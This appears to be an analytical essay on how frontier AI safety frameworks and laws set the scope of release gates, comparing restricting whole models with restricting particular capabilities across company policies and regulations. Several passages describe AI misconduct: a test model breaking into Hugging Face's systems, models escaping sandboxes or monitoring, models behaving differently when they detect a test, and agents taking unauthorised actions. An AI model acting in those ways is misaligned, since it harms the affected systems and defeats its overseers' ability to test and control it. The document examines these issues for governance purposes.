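# Restricting Whole Models or Particular Capabilities: The Scope of Release Gates in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

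## What a release gate is and what it can restrict

AI developers test their strongest models for dangerous abilities before release, and they respond to worrying results in different ways. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to approved organisations (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Two months later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, but redirected requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model.

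A release gate is a condition that a developer has to meet before it makes a model, or some use of a model, available. The gate's scope is what it restricts, which can be the whole model, a subject area, a kind of task, a group of users, or some mixture of these.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Because it is general-purpose, the same model can draft a contract, debug a web server and explain how a virus enters a cell. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in it is therefore dealing with a product that also has thousands of harmless uses.

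Developers look for such abilities with capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do at its best. A tester might give the model a program with a known flaw and see whether it can break in, or set two groups of novices the same laboratory planning task and let only one group use the model. The second test measures uplift, the help a model gives towards causing harm beyond what the person could get without it. Uplift is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. OpenAI's framework, for instance, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

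A capability threshold is a stated level of a dangerous ability at which a framework requires new protections, such as the level at which a model gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. A threshold is useful only if tests can reliably show whether a model has reached it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

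Safeguards are measures that lower the chance of harm from a model. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, check who holds an account, and add a classifier, a separate automated system that scans requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Some frameworks group safeguards into tiers. The developer assigns a model to a tier, and each tier has a fixed set of safeguards.

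According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, a developer usually starts by testing whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer applies safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release. Most of the argument about scope concerns that last judgement, because the threshold result alone rarely settles what should be restricted.

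### Trigger, label and restriction

Calling a model "high-risk" can conflate a trigger, a label and a restriction, all of which can differ in scope. The trigger is the finding that sets off the gate, and it usually concerns one domain, such as hacking. The label usually applies to the whole model, because the model is what has a name and a release date. The restriction is what users then cannot do.

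In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model, Alder, on forty tasks that involve breaking into industrial control software. Alder completes twenty-six, which exceeds the threshold of twenty set by the developer's framework. None of its other results, including those in biology, stand out. The framework puts Alder in Tier 3, which requires the developer to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before release.

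The developer could satisfy that by not releasing Alder or by giving only fifty power companies access. It could also open Alder to the public but send every question about computer security to an older model, block only the writing of working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), or block exploit writing for everyone except testers whose credentials it has checked. The same twenty-six tasks would trigger any of these restrictions, and the label would be Tier 3 in each case.

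The choice between these options depends on further beliefs that the test score doesn't provide. A developer who expects patient attackers to fool any classifier has a reason to shelve Alder. So does one who thinks that skill at breaking into control software is mostly skill at reading code, because blocking the first would then damage the second. (Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* similarly traces Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software.) If the rules for Tier 3 had read "approved users only", the developer would have made the choice in advance, whichever domain set off the gate. A tier with rules like that is a broad tier, meaning that its restrictions cover the whole model although the evidence concerns one or a few capabilities.

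The term "the whole model" can be ambiguous because one model can be released as more than one product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that share the same underlying model, one open to all users and the other available to organisations on application. Any dangerous ability the model has is present in both, so a label that tracks the ability belongs on both products, even though their restrictions differ.

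### The possible scopes, from widest to narrowest

Each restriction on this list leaves more of the model available than the one before it. The developer must also be able to make finer distinctions, first between people and then between requests.

1. No further training. The developer stops a training run or does not begin the next one. It has to notice the ability early, which means testing unfinished versions of the model and testing them well. If it notices late, it already has a set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which together make up the model), and it must guard or delete them. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve company policies it compared.

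2. No use even inside the company. The trained model exists, but staff may not run it, except perhaps for tests. The developer needs secure storage and real control over its own computers and employees. This scope deals with a danger that a ban on outside release leaves untouched: a model that acts on its own, or that speeds up AI research in a hazardous direction, needs no customer to cause trouble.

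3. No outside release. Staff use the model and nobody else does. The weights must not leak, and the model must stay within the systems that staff have opened to it. Developers try to ensure this with a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with limited access to networks and files.

4. Approved users only. The developer, or a cloud company working with it, runs the model and admits organisations that the developer has chosen. For Mythos Preview these were the launch partners and more than 40 others. The developer must be able to verify who they are, stop outsiders from borrowing their accounts, and cut off anyone who misbehaves. It does not need to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one, which is a large part of the appeal. How much safety this buys is another matter. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, ties the security value of a restriction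 to how long it delays each kind of actor, how useful the delayed capability is, and how many defenders get in.

5. A blocked subject area. Anybody may use the model, but not for virology, say. The developer needs a classifier that recognises the subject even when a user disguises it or splits it into innocent-looking steps, and it has to run that classifier where the user cannot switch it off. A blocked request can meet a refusal, or it can go to a less capable model, an arrangement known as fallback. Recognising a subject is probably easier than judging a purpose, so a wide block suits a developer in a hurry. Anthropic said as much about Fable 5: it accepted overly broad safeguards in order to release the model sooner, and by its own early figures fewer than 5% of sessions set them off. A developer could instead try to remove the subject from the model itself, by filtering the training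 data or by "unlearning" afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum treats the effectiveness of both as an open research matter, partly because a user can put the missing knowledge back in the request.

6. A blocked kind of task within a subject. Now the classifier has to separate requests that share a vocabulary. Under the October 2026 terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, everyone may use the generally available models to review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in their own source code, while classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or the validation of exploits. The words "their own" are awkward here, since a classifier reads text and the text may not show who owns the code. In Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, written while the company still withheld its Mythos-level capabilities from general use, it called safeguards that are both strong and precise enough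 "a major challenge". The line does move. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and no loss of robustness, though both claims are Anthropic's.

7. A blocked task for unchecked users only. The developer lifts the block for people whose identity and purpose it has verified, an arrangement called trusted access. It needs everything that a task-level block needs, plus identity checks, safeguards that differ from account to account, and (usually) stored records in which to spot abuse. The later terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out three access levels. Malware analysis opens at the lowest, exploit development at the next, and authorised attacks on systems such as power grids only at the highest, where an organisation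 may have up to 25 approved users. Individuals can apply for the lowest level alone, with a government photo ID. Extortion and denial-of-service attacks stay off limits at every level.

Developers combine these restrictions freely. In June 2026, Anthropic kept the biology, chemistry and cyber blocks in place for the public and lifted the cyber block for its cybersecurity partners. It planned to give selected biologists the same underlying model with the biology and chemistry blocks lifted but the cyber block still in place.

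### Why published weights remove most of the narrow scopes

A developer can enforce a list of approved users, or a block on a subject or task, only while requests pass through systems it controls. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware, where the developer has no account to suspend and no classifier runs unless the user installs one.

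Refusals that the developer has trained into the model remain in the published weights, but they are easy to remove. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which harmful fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) quickly undid safety training, sometimes with only dozens of examples. A narrow restriction could survive publication if the model really lacked the ability, but the Forum cautions that small datasets may be enough to restore what a developer has tried to make a model unlearn.

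So a developer that wants to publish weights is mostly limited to broad restrictions. It can release the model to everyone for any use they can get out of it, or it can keep the weights back, though there is some middle ground. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists a release committee's options as hosted access, early access for selected users, weights with built-in safeguards, and no release of weights. It also mentions a model vetted in advance that an operator hosts within its own boundary. Such a model need not be published. If the developer gives copies only to operators it has chosen, it keeps a kind of approved-users gate, but it then relies on those operators' security.

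*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that frontier models should stay behind structured access, meaning supervised use by vetted organisations, while educational models remain open to all. It argues that keeping weights unpublished limits the number of uncontrolled copies, and that a developer who has published them can no longer restrict their use. This seems right, but the limit holds only while nobody steals the weights, and it protects much less once a rival publishes a comparable model. Developers have at least planned for theft, as METR found measures to secure model weights in eleven of the twelve policies.

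### From GPT-2 to the first frameworks

The best-known early release gate restricted a model by size. In 2019, OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, a text-generating model, in four steps: a version with 124 million parameters (individual weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. The online post *Staged release* quotes these dates from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI planned to use the time between steps to notice problems and either fix them or let them inform the full release. Because the weights were public at each step, OpenAI could choose only how strong a version to publish and when, and could not block a subject or a user afterwards.

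Later models mostly reached the public through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive the answers. The weights stay with the developer, which made the narrow scopes practical. API access also made the old term less precise. *Staged release* lists several things it had come to mean: releasing a weaker version first, releasing to a small number of users first, or launching without features such as fine-tuning. Its author doubted that any of this mattered much for models that barely improved on their predecessors, but expected it to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse.

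Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

By then companies had begun to write their gates down in advance. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company policy followed in September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had done so. Unlike the GPT-2 release, these policies make an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer will apply stated protections. All twelve policies include the narrow response, safeguards for deployment, and nine also include the wide one, conditions for halting it.

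A release gate can restrict a whole model or only particular capabilities, and Anthropic used both approaches in one spring. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company went from giving access to a handful of organisations to a public release with safeguards in less than three months. When tests show that a frontier model has crossed a threshold in one domain, should its developer restrict the whole model or only the capability that crossed it, and what evidence should decide?

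## How company frameworks and laws set the scope of a restriction

Most company frameworks name the domain that triggers a gate but only partly specify the scope of the restriction. OpenAI's framework is the easiest to analyze because it has a published table listing the duties for each capability level. Some of those duties can be limited to one subject. Others, such as protecting the weights from theft, must cover the whole model, whichever test triggered them.

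### OpenAI's duties, threshold by threshold

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable). OpenAI tracks an ability only if it offers a plausible and measurable route to severe harm that is new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may still be concerned about abilities outside the three categories, but they don't trigger this gate. The first version, from 2023, also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

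Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" when it presents a meaningful risk of opening a route to severe harm that has no precedent.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice (someone with a basic technical background) make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then bring its security controls up to the High standard, and must have misuse safeguards of the same standard in place before it releases the model outside the company.

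A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can run whole attacks by itself against reasonably well-defended targets, or if it automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. The same two duties apply, and OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model with these skills might get around the sandboxes or monitoring it relies on to track every other risk. A High rating in cybersecurity therefore limits how freely staff can use the model for any project.

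Self-improvement has the lightest requirements, since a model that reaches the High threshold needs only security controls. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI treats High as an early milestone, by which it should have made progress on the larger investments that Critical would require.

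That leaves an odd gap, because a model could speed up OpenAI's own research a good deal and the table still wouldn't require misalignment safeguards before the whole staff started using it. A separate list of abilities that OpenAI is still studying narrows the gap somewhat, since it includes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any tracked category. But OpenAI labels that column "Potential response", which is weaker than a requirement.

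The Critical thresholds are much more demanding:

- In biology, the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat with no human involved.
- In cybersecurity, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone.
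- In self-improvement, it does the work of a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months.

At the Critical level, OpenAI has the same duty in all three categories: it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken alone, the word "specified" would let development resume once OpenAI had written the standard down. Elsewhere, the framework also calls for safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Its appendix of example safeguards covers only the High level, so in April 2025 there was no published Critical standard to meet.

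### Which of these duties can be narrow

Security controls can't be limited to one capability, because a thief who copies the weights gets every ability in them. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level also covers the whole model, since OpenAI doesn't train each ability separately. Misalignment safeguards are nearly as broad. OpenAI's examples include limiting the model's internet access, credentials and file system access, and those limits apply whatever task the model is doing.

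Misuse safeguards are therefore the only duty that can be limited to one subject. OpenAI's framework allows the company to justify them by arguing that users cannot get the capability from the model, that monitoring would catch users before they did unacceptable harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. Refusals and monitoring can target a single domain. A list of trusted users can control access to the whole model or only to its most dangerous capabilities, and the framework doesn't specify which.

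So OpenAI decides the scope of a restriction on outside users separately for each release. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership may act without the group's advice, though a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it. The group's recommendations are supposed to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That instruction allows a whole-model restriction, but whoever wants one has to justify it.

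OpenAI also treats marginal risk by domain. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards "in that capability area". It must judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. A rival's release of a model with weak safeguards against hacking would therefore not allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards against biological threats.

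### What the 2023 version barred

The first version (OpenAI, 2023) scored each model from "low" to "critical" in four categories, before and after safety measures. Only a model that scored "medium" or below after the measures could be released, and only one that scored "high" or below could be developed further. A score above the limit in any one category was enough to trigger the restriction. People sometimes describe this version as a ban on releasing anything rated above "medium", but a model rated higher before the measures could still be released if they lowered its score to "medium" or below.

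OpenAI could still release a model with a "high" score in hacking if it brought the score down, and it noted that restricting deployment to trusted parties might achieve this. It also explained that separate categories would allow domain-specific measures and reduce the need for "broader, more disruptive actions". From the start, OpenAI preferred narrow restrictions and intended to pause development or release only as a last resort.

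What changed in 2025 was mostly the way of showing that a restriction works. The 2023 method was to run the same tests again on the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI later called this approach flawed and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. The objection seems right, because a low score on a safeguarded model mixes two things together, how able the model is and how well the cover on it holds. If a model refuses to write exploits, its exploit score collapses, and the collapse says little about what happens when a determined attacker turns up. (OpenAI had promised worst-case testing in 2023 as well, so the old method wasn't quite that naive.)

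As a result, the labels now mean something different. Under the 2023 rule, any released model was rated "medium" or lower with its safeguards on. Since 2025, the label has described a model's ability without safeguards, and a separate report has covered the safeguards. A model can now carry the framework's most alarming label and still be on general sale.

OpenAI also changed the thresholds. In 2023, a model counted as Critical in cybersecurity if it could produce working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 definition requires this only for many hardened critical systems, which is a lower threshold. The biology threshold rose in one respect, because helping anyone at all to create a known weapon counted as Critical in 2023 but no longer does under the 2025 definition. Since the halt on development depends on the Critical rating, such changes can widen or narrow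 a whole-model restriction without changing any rule about scope.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not yet done so on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber ability. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite, already under way, of a document that mostly dated from 2023.

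No new version appears to have come out by the end of November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, still assessed Astra against the 2025 wording. Two days later, the company released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, described the company as still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its November models still used the High and Critical thresholds.

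The practices themselves are public, and they cover more than the 2025 table does. They followed a July incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI now requires its strictest security for any work that involves Astra or a cyber model, and for all other cyber-related work, whichever model is used. Its monitoring requirement is broader still, covering all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol, the company's previous flagship. For Astra, monitoring is also compulsory for all other use with tools.

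A finding about hacking therefore led OpenAI to monitor Astra inside the company, even when a researcher only wanted it to tidy a spreadsheet with a script. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

Whether OpenAI carried out the halt that its table prescribes is harder to settle. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new security requirements, while other Astra work continued. In August the finding was only that Astra might be Critical, so it is debatable whether the duty to halt had begun. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had also concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. Because no Critical standard was published beforehand, nobody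 outside the company can check that development resumed at the right point.

By November OpenAI had arranged these practices in a sequence. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move forward. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. The company also says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. These gates depend on how much access a model is about to get, regardless of which risk domain looks worst. If the eventual rewrite of OpenAI's framework follows these practices, it will restrict whole models inside the company but only particular capabilities in public releases.

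The November release is an example of this combination. Both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but only Astra reached High in self-improvement. Under the 2025 table, the self-improvement rating adds no requirements, because the cyber rating already requires the same security controls. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI still took extra precautions before it widened internal use of Astra in Codex, its programming tool. It evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments, and built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. For the public, it tightened the default limits on cyber requests and left the rest of the model available.

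In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, thezvi doubted, without being sure, that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology, and would have worried more had they not already been rated Critical in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rating is only partly reassuring, because some of the duties it triggers are wide and others are narrow. A Critical rating in one domain brings tighter security and closer monitoring for the whole model, which help against any kind of misuse, but it doesn't strengthen the misuse safeguards in other domains. For example, a filter that catches exploit-writing won't block a virology question.

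### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy around numbered AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. From late 2024, the policy split each level into a security standard, which covers the model's weights, and a deployment standard, which covers what users can do, so a threshold could require one without the other. The ability to help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons required both standards at the third level. The first threshold for automating AI research required the third-level security standard but, for deployment, only a written case about the risks of misalignment.

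The deployment standard was deliberately narrow. It required Anthropic to show that its safeguards would resist persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question. When Anthropic first applied the third safety level, in May 2025, it aimed the new deployment measures only at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy versions of that period set no threshold for hacking and only committed the company to keep investigating it. Anthropic nonetheless later withheld Mythos Preview over concerns about hacking, so the policy's list of thresholds was a poor guide to which capability would lead to the company's broadest restriction.

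Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and reorganised it around regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It also weakened the widest restriction available, Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The Semafor article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change concerns the development of the whole model, whereas OpenAI's clause about rivals loosens safeguards in one capability area at a time.

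Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", each defined within one domain, such as cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. In the third version, from September 2025, a model that reaches one of these levels for misuse can't go on general release until a company governance body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Each level also has a recommended degree of security for the model's weights. Much as in OpenAI's framework, a finding in one domain leads to security for the whole model but leaves open how to restrict its use. DeepMind extended the safety case requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for automating AI research, for which OpenAI's table lists only security requirements.

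Meta's first framework, from February 2025, was blunter. If a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios on Meta's list, the company would stop development. If a model would significantly help bring about such a scenario without enabling it, Meta would not release it until further measures had reduced the risk. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, which ruled out most finer restrictions.

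### What the laws attach to

Companies choose their own triggers in these policies, and a law can add triggers that they left out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. But the new document sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework does. It counts a risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

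It also covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The last is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. It sets three tiers for each of the other risks, and the top cyber tier repeats the 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word, but with a different consequence. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk enough. This rule applies to the model as a whole, though OpenAI can make the further measures as narrow as it likes.

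The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it, a threshold that does not measure any dangerous ability. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds. The label applies to the whole model and requires the developer to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it. Neither the label nor these duties block a release.

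The scope of any restriction comes from the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary text that developers can use to show that they comply with the law. A company that signs must assess the same four kinds of risk that OpenAI lists, define tiers for them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must act before going further. The Code's measures include filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting access to vetted users, and keeping the model off the market. So in Europe the label covers the whole model, but the developer chooses the restriction. The Commission can still require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

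Training compute is a rough stand-in for general ability, and OpenAI has recently proposed another. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company wants developers to prove that they have sufficient safeguards each time their models are about to pass a shared capability threshold. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. The first would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Unlike the domain-by-domain table of 2025, such a gate would apply to a model because of its general ability, even if nobody had seen it do anything dangerous.

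The proposal faces practical problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. A compute threshold also misses the gains from reasoning, but a regulator can at least count the chips.

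In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan take these weaknesses as a reason to regulate developers instead of models. The law could apply, for example, to any company whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. They also argue that some of the danger comes from a company's conduct as a whole, such as how it guards its secrets and what it lets unreleased models do, and that a rule that applies only once a particular model qualifies may come too late to address it.

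Events at OpenAI over the summer support the second point. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and the measures that followed mostly concerned how the company runs its research clusters. But a regulator with authority over the whole company still has to decide whether a worrying hacking result should hold back a model or only a filterable part of it. Entity-based rules seem best suited to inherently broad duties, like security and internal control. California's frontier AI law already mixes the two approaches. It defines the models it covers by training compute and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

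A US federal executive order of 2 June 2026 deals with vetting models before release. Vetting determines when someone examines a model, but it doesn't by itself determine what they may restrict afterwards.

China's draft export rules of October 2026 cover both tools with named attack capabilities and whole models deemed "world-leading". An official needs evidence that a tool can do a particular dangerous thing, but a model can be covered because of its rank alone, so one that leads the world in translation or school-level chemistry could presumably qualify. Rank also changes as other developers release new models, so a model might drop out of the class without becoming less dangerous. In both cases, the rules limit who may receive the technology, not what its users may ask of it.

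The table below compares the rules. In the company rows, the people who decide work for the developer or sit on its board.

| Framework or law | Trigger | What carries the label | What the rule restricts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 version | Score in any of four categories, after safety measures | The model | Release above "medium"; development above "high" | OpenAI's leadership; the board can overrule |
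| OpenAI, 2025 version, High | Threshold in one of three categories | The model, by category | Security for the whole model; in biology and cyber, misuse by domain; in cyber, also large-scale internal use | OpenAI's leadership; the board can reverse |
| OpenAI, 2025 version, Critical | Threshold in one of three categories | The model, by category | All further development, until Critical standards exist | OpenAI's leadership; the board can reverse |
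| OpenAI, legal framework | Remaining risk too high in a listed risk area | The model, by risk area | Release of the model, until measures reduce the risk | OpenAI, with its advisory group |
| Anthropic, late 2024 and 2025 versions | Threshold for weapons or AI research | The model, by safety level | Security for the whole model; misuse by domain | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
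| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Critical capability level in one domain | The model, by domain | General release, until a safety case passes | Company governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 version | Help towards a listed catastrophe | The model | Release, or all development | Meta's leadership |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training compute, or designation | The model | Developer's choice, up to no release; recall in reserve | The developer, under the Commission |
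| China's draft export rules | Named attack capability, or "world-leading" status | The tool or the model | Export | Chinese authorities |
| Entity-based proposal | Developer's size, such as research spending | The company | Company conduct across all its models | A regulator |

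## The case for restricting the whole model

The argument for whole-model restrictions is scattered across essays, policy proposals and explanations of particular releases. Its most prominent recent advocates help to run AI companies, and they want such restrictions at certain points in a model's life, not after every worrying test. Put together, the case has four premises:

1. Dangerous abilities grow out of general ability, so a list of named dangers will miss some of them.
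2. Some harm never passes through a user's request. Thieves can copy the weights, staff can use the model inside the company, and the model can take actions that nobody authorised.
3. A limit on the whole model is simpler to apply and to verify than a limit on one capability.
4. A developer can loosen a restriction later but can't fully undo a release.

These premises support different restrictions. The risk of theft, for example, is a reason to guard a model closely or delay training it, but withholding the model from customers does little to prevent theft.

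### Dangers that nobody has listed

OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three kinds of ability, which is enough only if the next dangerous ability belongs to one of them. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave a reason to doubt this in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of 22 November 2026. Developers, he explains, don't build a model by adding one skill after another. They train it to predict an enormous body of text, a stage known as pretraining, and then use methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to draw out abilities that it already has in latent form. Nobody decides during pretraining that the model will be good at hacking. (How closely different abilities move together is an empirical matter, which researchers have studied directly.)

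Pachocki proposes to track pretraining itself, through perplexity. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text that it did not see in training, it gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

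Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and n is the number of tokens. Lower scores are better. A model that was certain and right every time would score 0, and one that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Strictly, perplexity is e raised to this score, though people often call both "perplexity".

The table below lists the scores in Pachocki's post. The last two rows come from a summary by The Vanguard USA (2026), a news site. The third column converts each score into a typical (geometric mean) probability, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

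| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
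| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The test text is part of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, and the probabilities would differ on other material. On this text, only about ten percentage points separate GPT-3.5 from a model that solves open mathematical problems. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes him as saying that he doesn't know which abilities will come next either, and that "we may not be testing for them today".

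He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A limit like this would restrict development itself, even if every test for hacking or virology found no dangerous capabilities. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took the same position eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

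According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his measure, perplexity. It is hard to compare between laboratories, misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, the score will change less, while each small improvement will bring a larger jump in ability. Developers who wanted a series of limits would then have to set them closer and closer together without knowing what the minimum is.

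The failure to register reasoning is probably the worst of these for a release gate. thezvi observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. Yet during that period, in 2025, tests for biological weapons risk detected something the general measure would have missed, and several companies added safeguards in response.

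OpenAI has tried before to allow for dangers it couldn't name, with an "unknown unknowns" category in its 2023 framework that it dropped in 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post generally critical of the new version, supports dropping the category, arguing that it never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it. Any new model might have an unnamed danger, so the possibility of one doesn't help a developer decide when to stop. Pachocki's proposal handles this better because it ties the limit to how well people can monitor a model, which they can at least try to measure.

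A developer can look for unlisted dangers while the model stays in use, as OpenAI does by monitoring internal work on every subject. This is the best reply to the worry about such dangers, but monitoring is a weaker safeguard than not training the model, because it may miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

### Harm without a malicious user

Most narrow restrictions operate between a user and the model. They are designed for dangerous requests that a refusal or a classifier can block. They can't stop a thief who has copied the weights, and staff may be using a version of the model without customer safeguards. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks by itself, can also do damage even when its assigned task is harmless.

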